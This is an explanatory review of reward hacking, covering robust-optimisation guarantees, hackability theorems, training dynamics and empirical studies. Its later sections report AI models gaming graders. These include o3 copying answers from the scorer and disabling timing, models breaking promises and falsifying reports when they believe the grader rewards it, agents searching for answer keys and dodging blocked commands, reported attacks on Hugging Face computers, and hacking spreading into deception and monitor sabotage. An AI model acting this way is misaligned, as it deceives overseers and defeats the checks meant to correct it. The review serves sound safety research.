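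4. Let the opponent choose the remainder. It does most damage by making the remainder low wherever the new policy goes more often than the proxy explains, and high wherever it goes less often.

The result is

guarantee = r · E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²).

The guarantee is the new policy's smallest possible gain over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. Subtracting E² removes the part of the change in behaviour that follows the proxy.

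Suppose a household robot's reference policy divides its time equally between vacuuming, dusting and resting, whose rescaled proxy rewards are 1, 0.37 and −1.37. A new policy that only vacuums has an E of 1. Its L is 3 for vacuuming and 0 for dusting and resting, so χ² is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2. With r = 0.4, the guarantee is 0.4 − 0.92 = −0.52, so the robot may well be worse than before. With r = 0.9, it is 0.9 − 0.44 = 0.46, so the robot must be better.

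With only three behaviours and r = 0.4, exactly two reward functions fit the evidence.

| Behaviour | Proxy reward | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 1 | −0.52 | 1.32 |
| Dust | 0.37 | 1.40 | −1.11 |
| Rest | −1.37 | −0.88 | −0.21 |

This is the game of actions a and b with different numbers. The max-min policy vacuums 58% of the time, dusts 42% and never rests, which earns 0.29 under both candidates. It mixes vacuuming and dusting because the evidence doesn't show which one is valuable, and it excludes resting because both candidates give it a below-average reward.

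With r = 0.9, the same mixture is still the max-min policy, and its guarantee rises to 0.66. ORPO's formula is closely related to the exact max-min calculation, but it would choose about 71% vacuuming and 29% dusting, which guarantees only 0.60.

The reference policy always has a guarantee of 0, because it has E = 0 and χ² = 0. The policy with the highest guarantee must therefore have a guarantee of at least 0. If the assumed correlation is right and the optimisation succeeds, the max-min policy can't earn less true reward than the reference policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not count it as a reward hack.

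The opponent also drops out of the formula, leaving a one-player objective that rewards a high proxy return and penalises unfamiliar behaviour. Liu and colleagues cite earlier proofs that planning against rectangular sets of rewards is likewise equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty. An engineer who adds such a penalty is therefore, in effect, planning against an opponent.

### What happened in the experiments

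Liu and colleagues tested their method in the five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues had used.

- In the traffic simulator, the proxy counts speed where the true reward counts commuting time.
- In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In the glucose simulator, the agent doses insulin. The proxy counts the cost to the patient, and the true reward counts the health risk.
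- In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In the language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

The last stand-in is imperfect, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack their larger reward model too.

In the table below, the guarantee is the worst-case reward in standard deviations. It leaves out the pairs that the reference policy never visited.

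| Environment | Reference, true reward | ORPO, true reward | Max-min, true reward | ORPO, guarantee | Max-min, guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

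In all five environments, the max-min policies have better guarantees than ORPO and a higher true reward than the reference policy. ORPO earns more true reward than the max-min policies in three of the five, but in the pandemic simulator it hacked the proxy, raising the proxy reward from −12.01 to −10.61 while the true reward fell.

The signs in the last two columns matter more than the comparison. On this scale the reference policy has a guarantee of 0 and every trained policy in the table has a negative guarantee, so by the theory's standard, a designer who cared only about the worst case should have kept the reference policy. The max-min policies turned out well, but this didn't follow from the theorem. The evidence that they didn't hack is their true reward, which the experimenters could measure only because they had written the reward function themselves.

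Part of the gap comes from estimating L. In a large environment nobody can count visits to every pair, so both methods estimate L from the output of a discriminator, a second network trained to tell the two policies' visits apart. In the original ORPO code, the discriminator's loss in the traffic simulator stayed near 1.4, about the same as guessing. Liu and colleagues trained it for longer, and this alone improved ORPO's guarantee from −19,600 to −13,500 in traffic and from −27.5 to −8.8 in glucose. The longer training also raised the total training time for glucose from about 7 hours to 37.

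### Choosing r

The correlation r is a property of the proxy and the true reward, so ideally a designer would measure it. For example, people could score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, and the designer could compare their scores with the proxy. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to select r. They trained a policy for each value from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The selected values were 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for the tomatoes and the language model.

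This procedure doesn't need the true reward, an advantage over how ORPO's penalty was tuned. But each value of r allows a different set of reward functions, so the guarantees being compared are worst cases over different sets. The tomato policy trained with r = 0.4 has a guarantee of −1.66 if the correlation is really 0.1, and of −0.05 if it is really 0.9. A designer who picks r because the resulting guarantee looks good is choosing what to assume about the correlation based on the result they want.

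The choice of r also affects the true reward a great deal. In the traffic simulator, the max-min policies trained with r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 beat the reference policy's true reward of −1,004. Those trained with 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 all did worse, with true rewards between −1,034 and −1,428. In the tomato world, r = 0.4 gave 8.24 and r = 0.7 gave 0.16, against 5.96 for the reference policy. ORPO also did badly there, and its true reward never reached 1 at the penalties corresponding to the same nine correlations.

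Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low r to overcaution, but that can't be the whole explanation. A policy whose only fault was overcaution would imitate the reference policy and score about 5.96 in the tomato world, but the policy trained with r = 0.1 scored 0.13. Its share of time on pairs the reference policy never visited was also over 100 times that of the policy trained with r = 0.4. Training probably failed to find the cautious policy that the formula favours. Liu and colleagues advise starting with a moderate r, around 0.3 or 0.4, which did well in the two environments where they studied the question in detail.

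### Where the reference policy never goes

A state-action pair that the reference policy never visits doesn't affect the correlation, the mean or the standard deviation. The opponent can therefore make the pair's reward arbitrarily low without contradicting the evidence, so a policy that spends any time there has no guaranteed minimum reward.

Rare visits are nearly as bad. Suppose the reference policy visits some pair once in 10,000 steps, and a new policy always stays there and earns a rescaled proxy reward of 3. Then χ² is 9,999, and with r = 0.4 the guarantee is about −90. The new policy could be excellent, but one visit in 10,000 is too little evidence to guarantee that.

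In the experiments, a literal calculation would have given minus infinity to every policy that visited any state-action pair the reference policy never visits. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded these unfamiliar pairs and reported separately how often each policy visited them. For the tomato-watering task, they also wrote out the full guarantee with the lowest possible reward left unspecified. A version of ORPO with the better discriminator has a guarantee of −1.09 on familiar pairs, better than the max-min policy's −1.37, but it spends 0.003% of its time on unfamiliar pairs, compared with 0.001% for the max-min policy. The max-min policy has the better full guarantee only if an unfamiliar pair could have a reward below about −13,500 standard deviations. That seems far-fetched for watering tomatoes, but it might not be for an agent that could do irreversible damage.

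This limit applies where reward hacks tend to occur. Blocking the ramp is a problem because ordinary drivers don't do it, and learned rewards are also least reliable for behaviour unlike the data they were learned from. The worst-case planner avoids the hack only because it avoids everything unfamiliar, including improvements that nobody has tried.

### Without an assumption, no guarantee

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows what happens when the whole environment is like the unvisited part. In its model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which an unknown corruption may have changed. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. In another, a house robot finds that standing in the shower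 short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

If any true reward and any corruption are possible, choosing the policy with the best worst-case reward is useless, because the true reward might be 0 everywhere and so every policy guarantees 0. Everitt and colleagues therefore use regret, the difference between how much reward the agent gets and how much it could have got if it had known the true reward function. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

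The proof pairs any true reward function R with 1 − R, which is also possible and, under some other corruption, produces exactly the same observations. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both cases. Whatever it gains under one it loses under the other, so its two regrets add up to the difference between the best and the worst policy. At least one regret must therefore be at least half that difference.

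The robot's true reward might be 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, or the reverse. If it spends a fraction x of its time in the shower, its regret per step is 1 − x in the first case and x in the second. Its worst-case regret is lowest, at 0.5 per step, when it divides its time equally, so the observed reward doesn't affect what it should do.

Some restriction on how the proxy can go wrong is therefore necessary, and the correlation assumption is one. Everitt and colleagues, like Laidlaw and colleagues later, reject the assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one. That assumption is false in the boat and shower examples. Everitt and colleagues instead assume that the designer has made some states safe from corruption and that at most q of the others are corrupt.

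Even this isn't enough for an agent that acts on its best guess. They construct environments in which the agent can go anywhere and stay there, good states are plentiful, and only two states are corrupt. An agent that knows about the possible corruption and maximises its expected true reward can still have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that aren't known to be safe. With ten such states, the regret is 0.9. This happens because the agent explores and then stays in the state that looks best, which may be corrupt.

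An agent does better here by dividing its time among the states. If good states are plentiful, as assumed, the ten true rewards average at least 0.55, so an agent that divided its time equally would have a regret of at most 0.45. Everitt and colleagues likewise find that randomising can partly protect an agent when high-reward states far outnumber corrupt ones. Mixing brings the same kind of gain as in the game of actions a and b.

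The agent does better still with more varied evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence to correct a faulty reading in the shower. But an agent could also learn about the shower from elsewhere, for example if a supervisor in the lab assesses a description of a robot standing in it. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the entire true reward function if it can observe every state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the observations are corrupt, so a majority vote gives the right answer; if one state may be corrupt, observations from three states are enough.

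The theorem covers only errors that depend on where the agent is when it observes. If the supervisor misjudges the shower in the same way from every viewpoint, the votes agree and are wrong. This matters for reward hacking because the mistake is often in the designer's objective rather than in a sensor.

### Narrowing the collection with features

To avoid overcaution, Liu and colleagues assume more about the true reward. In a variant of their method, it is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, and only the weights are unknown. The opponent can choose any non-negative weights that fit the correlation, but it can no longer choose a separate reward for each pair.

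This links familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. If the distance between cars matters on the open road, it matters by the same amount on the ramp. The opponent also can't make an unvisited pair infinitely bad if the pair's features are ordinary. However, the reference policy's behaviour must be varied enough for the evidence to constrain all the weights.

Against this weaker opponent, the variant's policies have guarantees of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. Both are positive, so these policies are guaranteed to beat the reference policy under every reward in this collection. The corresponding figures are −0.06 and −1.11 for the general max-min policies, and −0.69 and −2.41 for ORPO. In the pandemic simulator, the variant also had the highest true reward of the methods compared, at −9.90.

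The guarantees depend on the list of features. The positive ones use only the features in the proxy, which leaves out commuting time in one case and political cost in the other. When Liu and colleagues let the opponent use the features of the true reward, the guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17. In traffic, the general max-min policy then did better, at −0.06. The delivery robot's specification had the same weakness because it left out parcels. If a designer leaves out a feature of the true reward, the guarantee does not cover that reward. For glucose, Liu and colleagues did not attempt a list, because choosing the right health indicators would have required medical expertise.

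Even if the guarantee isn't useful, the designer can use the opponent's weights to decide which part of the reward to examine first. Against the general max-min policy in traffic, the opponent put a weight of 0.96 on the distance between cars and almost nothing on speed or acceleration.

### Asking instead of assuming

All of these methods use only evidence gathered before training starts. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect more evidence during training. Their method first trains a policy on the current proxy. A person then compares pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, and says which is better. The method learns a correction from these answers, adds it to the proxy, and repeats the cycle.

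If the proxy ranks a bad run above a good one, the method could raise the reward for the good run or lower it for the bad one, and the person's preference doesn't determine which. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer to lower it for the bad run, because in most known cases of reward hacking the proxy rewards something too highly. Where the person and the proxy agree, the method is designed to leave the proxy unchanged.

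In the traffic case, the trained cars would block the ramp, the person would prefer the ordinary driving, and so the reward for blocking would fall. The designer would then see the behaviour that the correlation gave no information about. A worst-case planner would have stayed away from the ramp and learned nothing about it.

On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat all the alternatives tested, and it needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. It also suits designers who have no good reference policy. The max-min approach is much less attractive to them because staying close to a poor policy protects very little. But the method has to let the policy hack before it can correct the proxy, which is acceptable in a simulator and may not be elsewhere. The designer also still relies on the original proxy for any hack that has not yet appeared in a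 run.

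## A trained policy compared with an optimal adversary

An optimal opponent uses a loophole whether or not anybody has seen it before. An algorithm that solves a graph game accounts for every strategy in the arena, so an obscure winning move counts as much as an obvious one. Training, by contrast, compares only the behaviors that the current policy produces, and it changes the policy a little at a time.

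A trained policy can therefore miss hacks that an optimal player would find. It can also settle on behaviour that scores poorly even on its own proxy reward, in which case it isn't a best response to any opposing strategy.

### How a behaviour spreads in training

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average for the group of attempts, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

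The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes a formula for this process from population genetics. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction f of attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage of Ā, then each batch changes the behaviour's log-weight by

κη · f · Ā,

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour's probability is proportional to e raised to its log-weight. If f is 0, the behaviour gains nothing, however much reward it would have earned.

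Suppose a fraction f of attempts are hacks, the rest are honest work, and the hack's advantage exceeds that of honest work by g. Advantages average to zero, so the hack's is g(1 − f) and honest work's is −gf. Each batch then raises the log-odds of the hack by 2κη · g · f(1 − f), which is very small when the hack is rare. If g stays constant, the time the hack takes to reach half of all attempts depends strongly on its starting share.

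| Hack's share at the start | Time to reach half of all attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 unit |
| 1% | 8 units |
| 0.1% | 76 units |

A training run may be long enough for the first hack to dominate the policy's behavior, yet end before anyone notices the third hack. From its first move, an optimal opponent would use whichever hack earned the most reward.

Behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict behaviour afterwards, but a behaviour's frequency could change dramatically during training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the formula, which combines a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage, gave better predictions in practice, including predictions of how changing the reward function would suppress misbehaviour. The same equations imply that reward stops rising at about the level the model could already reach by taking the best of several attempts.

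A trait can also spread during training without itself increasing reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait's average level into selection and transmission. Selection depends on how closely the trait correlates with reward, and transmission covers changes in the trait itself from one round to the next. In a training run on school maths problems, the equation accurately accounted for changes in features of the model's internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, though the size of the change varied. A trained policy may well include a trait merely because it accompanied success during a search, which is no reason for an optimal strategy to include it.

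### When a hack must exist

The main theorems about reward hacking concern which hacks exist, and they depend on which policies are considered. Skalse and colleagues prove one result for sets that contain an open region, meaning a policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, they rank all the policies in the set in the same order.

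The set of all randomised policies contains an open region, so the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give all policies the same value.

This is because the return is linear in a policy's visit counts. In an open region, those counts can change in any direction the environment permits, so a hack is available unless both returns rise fastest in the same direction.

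For example, a coding agent might choose between a full fix, a partial fix and doing nothing. The true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy rewards are the same except that the partial fix gets 0.51. One policy chooses each option with probability 1/3. A second policy raises the probability of a partial fix by 0.2 and lowers that of a full fix by 0.101 and of doing nothing by 0.099. Its proxy return is 0.001 higher than the first policy's and its true return is 0.001 lower, so an error of 0.01 in one reward is enough to make the pair of reward functions hackable.

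Skalse and colleagues consider two ways a designer could exclude policies that training would never produce. One is to keep only policies whose return is close to the best, and the other is to keep only policies that are nearly deterministic but still explore a little. The theorem still applies in both cases because both sets contain open regions.

On a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues show that every reward function has an unhackable partner that neither values all policies equally nor ranks them exactly as the original does. The proof gradually changes one reward function towards another that would reverse the order of some pair of policies. Before the order reverses, the pair must tie, and a tie doesn't count as a hack. The cleaning robot that either cleans each room or leaves it has only eight policies, which is why a proxy that ignored the kitchen could be unhackable.

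This theorem needed a correction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the proof depends on an unstated assumption that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. If they do, any return rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant along that line, so two returns that aren't constant must rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders.

The simplified CodeWorld example falls into this gap. Its three policies have visit counts of (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10), which lie on a line, and its two rewards rank them in opposite orders. With only two actions in one state, every pair of rewards must be equivalent, trivial or fully opposed. The example therefore looks more like a zero-sum game than a realistic task would. The correction excludes only degenerate cases like this one and doesn't change the broader conclusions.

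### What existence says about training

The theorems and the definition of hackability assume nothing about the path training takes. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict, because a pair of policies counts even if one of them is complex behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so missing that policy is not a serious concern.

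The two arrows show which change raises each return fastest. If training takes a small step along the proxy's arrow, the true return changes in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the arrows. This step is a hack only if the angle is above 90 degrees, whereas any angle above 0 degrees is enough for some small change to be a hack.

In the example of the three fixes, the angle at the starting policy is about 0.7 degrees. The proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, but training on either would lead to full fixes nearly all the time. Real updates are noisier because they rely on samples.

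The angle can widen during training as the policy runs out of changes that increase both rewards. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which both rewards rose at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. In one set of experiments they cite, Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in five of nine settings, each with a faulty proxy built by hand. All nine proxies were imperfect, so the theorem for open regions could not have distinguished the settings with reward hacking from those without it.

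### Policies that settle for too little

Small text games make it possible to check how far a trained policy falls short of an optimal adversary. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of grid puzzles from 2017, for language models. Each puzzle has an observed reward (the proxy), which the agent trains on, and a hidden reward (the true reward), which measures what the puzzle's makers wanted. The prompts name the available moves but don't describe the objective.

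In Absent Supervisor, the short path crosses a tile that always lowers the agent's hidden reward but lowers its observed reward only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent gets observed reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track. An agent can therefore keep collecting observed reward by stepping on and off a single arrow tile, without going around the track.

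Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before this training, the models scored near the bottom on both rewards.

| Puzzle and model | Observed reward after training | Hidden reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B and 14B | about 22 | about 0 |

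In Absent Supervisor, hidden reward at these sizes ended well above where it started. Relative to the untrained model, this isn't reward hacking in the strict sense, because both rewards rose. Training left the designer better off than before, which a strict opponent would not have allowed, but still worse off than they could be.

In Boat Race, all the trained models went back and forth on one tile. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models found this trick immediately, GRPO reinforced it, and the models never tried completing laps. The researchers call completing laps the best policy overall, with an estimated maximum observed reward of 50. But a larger model that completed laps without any training on the puzzle had an observed reward of only 24, with a nearly perfect hidden reward of 48. So the observed reward may be about the same for laps and the trick. If that is right, an agent that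 perfectly maximised observed reward would have little reason to prefer one over the other, and the result would depend on which one the policy tried first.

The clearest case in which trained models fell short of optimal play is Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same and the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. Models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. They seldom reached the goal, and drowning quickly scored better than wandering because each step loses one point and drowning ends the episode. One run of the largest model scored close to the maximum of about 45, but its other runs did not.

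Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies at the smaller sizes. Neither giving credit step by step nor showing the model more of its own history made a difference. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe shortcut without preventing it. A small bonus for randomness had no useful effect, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent. Random variation in the next few words is a poor way to discover a different plan that takes many steps to earn a reward.

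In other experiments, researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the reward or the training. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on logic problems with two automatic checkers. When the reward came from a checker that tested only whether outputs were right on the given cases, the gap between that reward and a stricter one grew steadily, to about 3.5 points after 500 steps. No gap appeared when the stricter checker supplied the reward. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks and finds substantially more hacking in R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning. The checker experiment is better evidence of cause because only the reward differed between its two runs.

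### Models that know what the user wanted

The models in the gridworlds might have misunderstood the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. That explanation is much less plausible for frontier models.

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave OpenAI's o3 model programming and AI research tasks. In one task from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the scorer's running code for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism needed for accurate timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intentions, and o3 answered "no" every time.

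Changing the prompt hardly reduced hacking on another task. With the original prompt, o3 planned a hack in 16 of 20 attempts. It did so in 19 of 20 when asked to use methods that the task's designer had probably intended, and in 16 when told "Please do not cheat". It planned a hack in 14 attempts when told "Please do not reward hack", and also in 14 when told that the work would support research into Alzheimer's disease. With 20 attempts per prompt, these differences could be due to chance. Human testers had a financial incentive to get high scores on METR's tasks, but METR knows of only one who cheated in this way.

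How often o3 hacked depended heavily on the task. METR found hacks in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and they were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have both suggested hacking and made loopholes easier to find. A perfect score maximiser would hack wherever hacking raised its score, but nobody knows how many HCAST tasks that would include.

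These scores were also not rewards. METR notes that a model is not rewarded for doing well on an outside evaluation, so a hack there is evidence of what it learned in training. A best response depends on the payoffs of the current game, whereas a deployed policy repeats behavior that earlier payoffs reinforced. On one coding task, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored nearby and wrote code to read them, although there were none to find. The models that Gui tested searched for leaked answers in the same way. An optimal player who knew the arena would not run these searches.

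A model can describe a behaviour as unwanted and still produce it out of something like habit, so awareness doesn't settle whether these models are playing strategically. To distinguish strategy from habit, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about the score and see whether its behaviour changes in response.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test with OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its output.

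1. Write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. In one case the grader likes single quotation marks in code and the company's leadership likes double ones.
2. Write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and measure how far their behaviour differs.

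The second authority is included because, in early trials, models that learned only the grader's preference often inferred that users would want the same thing, so following the grader looked the same as serving the user.

The method passed most of its checks on models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please one authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

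They then applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's preference increased from the early stages to the late ones. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and European law, the result changed comparatively little.

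The largest effect was in a test of honesty, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then received a coding task it could complete only with that tool.

| Stage of training | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the company's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It largely stopped breaking them when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

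Training a model to hack had a similar effect. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Some of this difference may arise because a model can learn one narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without learning to follow the grader's preferences in general.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no increase in reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the implanted beliefs may have been too weak to affect what the model did. Weak beliefs could explain a missing effect, but not the 78-point gap in the late o3 model. Reinforcement learning therefore seems able to produce reward-seeking,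 though it doesn't always do so.

### Hacking and other misbehaviour

Learning to hack a reward can also change behaviour unrelated to it. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to hack in its production training environments became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero's summary of the work in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), later training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

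*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication in a simple open-source environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Reward hacking again increased other misbehaviour. Closing the loopholes reduced it, as did inoculation prompting, in which the developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. A third remedy, instilling a protective belief through invented documents before training, failed even though tests suggested that the model had absorbed the belief.

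Inoculation prompting is hard to fit into a graph game. Giving the model permission to hack leaves the hack and its reward unchanged, but the model learns something different from it. In a graph game, only a strategy's payoff matters, and how a player came to use the strategy has no effect on what the player does in another arena. A trained policy's history clearly does affect what it does elsewhere, and the Price equation suggests one reason. If hacking and a disregard for instructions tend to occur together, rewarding hacking will also spread the disregard, and permission to hack weakens the connection between them.

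### Two accounts of the adversary

On one account, the adversary is the training process, which is weak because it starts from what the model can do, amplifies what already happens, and has no plan. Rogero's review describes, for example, a reward that OpenAI created to give its chatbot a "nerdy" personality. Answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins scored higher, so the trained models mentioned them more. Their answers then became training data for new models, which also mentioned such creatures, although no human or machine was trying to cause this.

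On the other account, the adversary is the trained model, which can work out what the grader checks and plan around it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current methods produce models that seek high scores, and that penalizing cheating sometimes trains them to cheat more cleverly. Rogero collects cases of escalation. When developers at Qwen blocked certain commands for fetching code from GitHub, their agents tried others. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the benchmark and searched the internet for the answer key, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

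The two accounts are compatible because a weak process can select a strong player, as the formula for how behaviours spread shows. Suppose each training environment has its own trick, which the model tries in 1% of attempts there. The model also has a general habit of working out what the grader checks, which appears in 0.1% of attempts in every environment. Both have the same advantage when they occur. In a single environment, the trick gets ten times as much reinforcement as the habit. If training covers 100 environments equally, each trick appears in only 0.01% of all attempts, and the habit gets ten times as much reinforcement as any one trick. With ten environments, the habit and each trick get equal reinforcement. This assumes that practising the habit in one environment strengthens it in the others.

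*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a more careful toy model. The rarer the habit is at first, the more varied training must be for it to win, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training set-ups and models. If the framework is right, developers who broaden training to make a model generally useful may also be selecting for reward-seeking.

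### What changes as models improve

Under the selection account, a more capable model can hack more or less than a weaker one. It can carry out more elaborate hacks, so hacks that once had a share of 0 can appear and spread. But it also succeeds honestly more often, which reduces the advantage of hacking. In the CodeWorld example, written code passed the tests 60% of the time and copied code always did. While copying is rare, its lead is 0.82 standard deviations of the reward. If the model improves until its own code passes 95% of the time, the lead falls to 0.23, and copying spreads less than a third as fast. Hacking should then be concentrated on tasks that are still too hard for the model.

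This fits the mixed evidence that Rogero reviews. Two comparisons found that more capable models generally hack more, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. A third, on long coding tasks, found the opposite. Models that don't hack on standard tasks may start again on harder versions, and hacks are becoming more sophisticated whether or not they are becoming more common.

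Under the strategic account, a model that tracks its grader will hack where it predicts that hacking will score well, and avoid hacking where it predicts a check. As such models improve, they should get closer to a best response to the grader, even in situations that never came up in training. This is harder to measure, because a falling rate of hacking on tests could mean either that the model has stopped hacking or that it has become better at detecting tests. Under the selection account, the same fall would usually be a good sign.

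The two accounts also imply different repairs. If training only amplifies what it samples, penalising a hack that makes up most of the hacking will remove most of the problem, at least until another hack spreads. If the model tracks the grader, it will learn from the penalty what the grader marks down and continue to track it. METR suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then correcting the scoring code, rather than penalising the model when the monitor catches it. That advice is sound under either account, because a closed loophole yields no reward, whether the model tries it out of habit or as part of a plan.

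The late o3 model's sensitivity to the grader is a reason for designers to take leader-follower games more seriously when forecasting, since these games assume a player who responds to the proxy. It doesn't support returning to the zero-sum model, because o3 pursued the score, which an opponent of the designer would ignore. Even a very strong player may not be optimal. Superhuman Go programs, for example, have lost to opponents who found their weaknesses.

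## When the designer does not know the arena

A program that solves a graph game needs a complete list of vertices and edges before it starts. The CodeWorld developers had no such list, even for an environment they had set up, and they discovered the leaked answers only when models used them.

A designer may lack three kinds of knowledge about an arena:

- how likely each action is to lead to each state;
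- which states a run can reach;
- which actions the agent can take.

Repeated trials can reveal the probabilities under certain conditions, and they usually reveal new states too. Unknown actions are the hardest to deal with, and many reward hacks are actions the designer never considered.

### Learning a game by playing it

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) shows that a player can learn an unknown game even while an opponent tries to hinder it. The games are two-player stochastic games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. In each state, both players choose an action simultaneously, and the pair of actions determines the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. The learner starts without knowing these payoffs or probabilities.

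Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm, R-max, has no separate exploration phase because they doubt that exploring first and then using the results can work against an opponent. The opponent may be able to keep play away from whatever the learner wants to explore.

1. Build a model in which every pair of actions in every state pays the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that pays it forever.
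2. Calculate the policy with the best worst case in this model over the next T steps, and follow it.
3. Record what happens. Once a pair of actions has occurred often enough in a state, replace the invented entry with the observed results and return to step 2.

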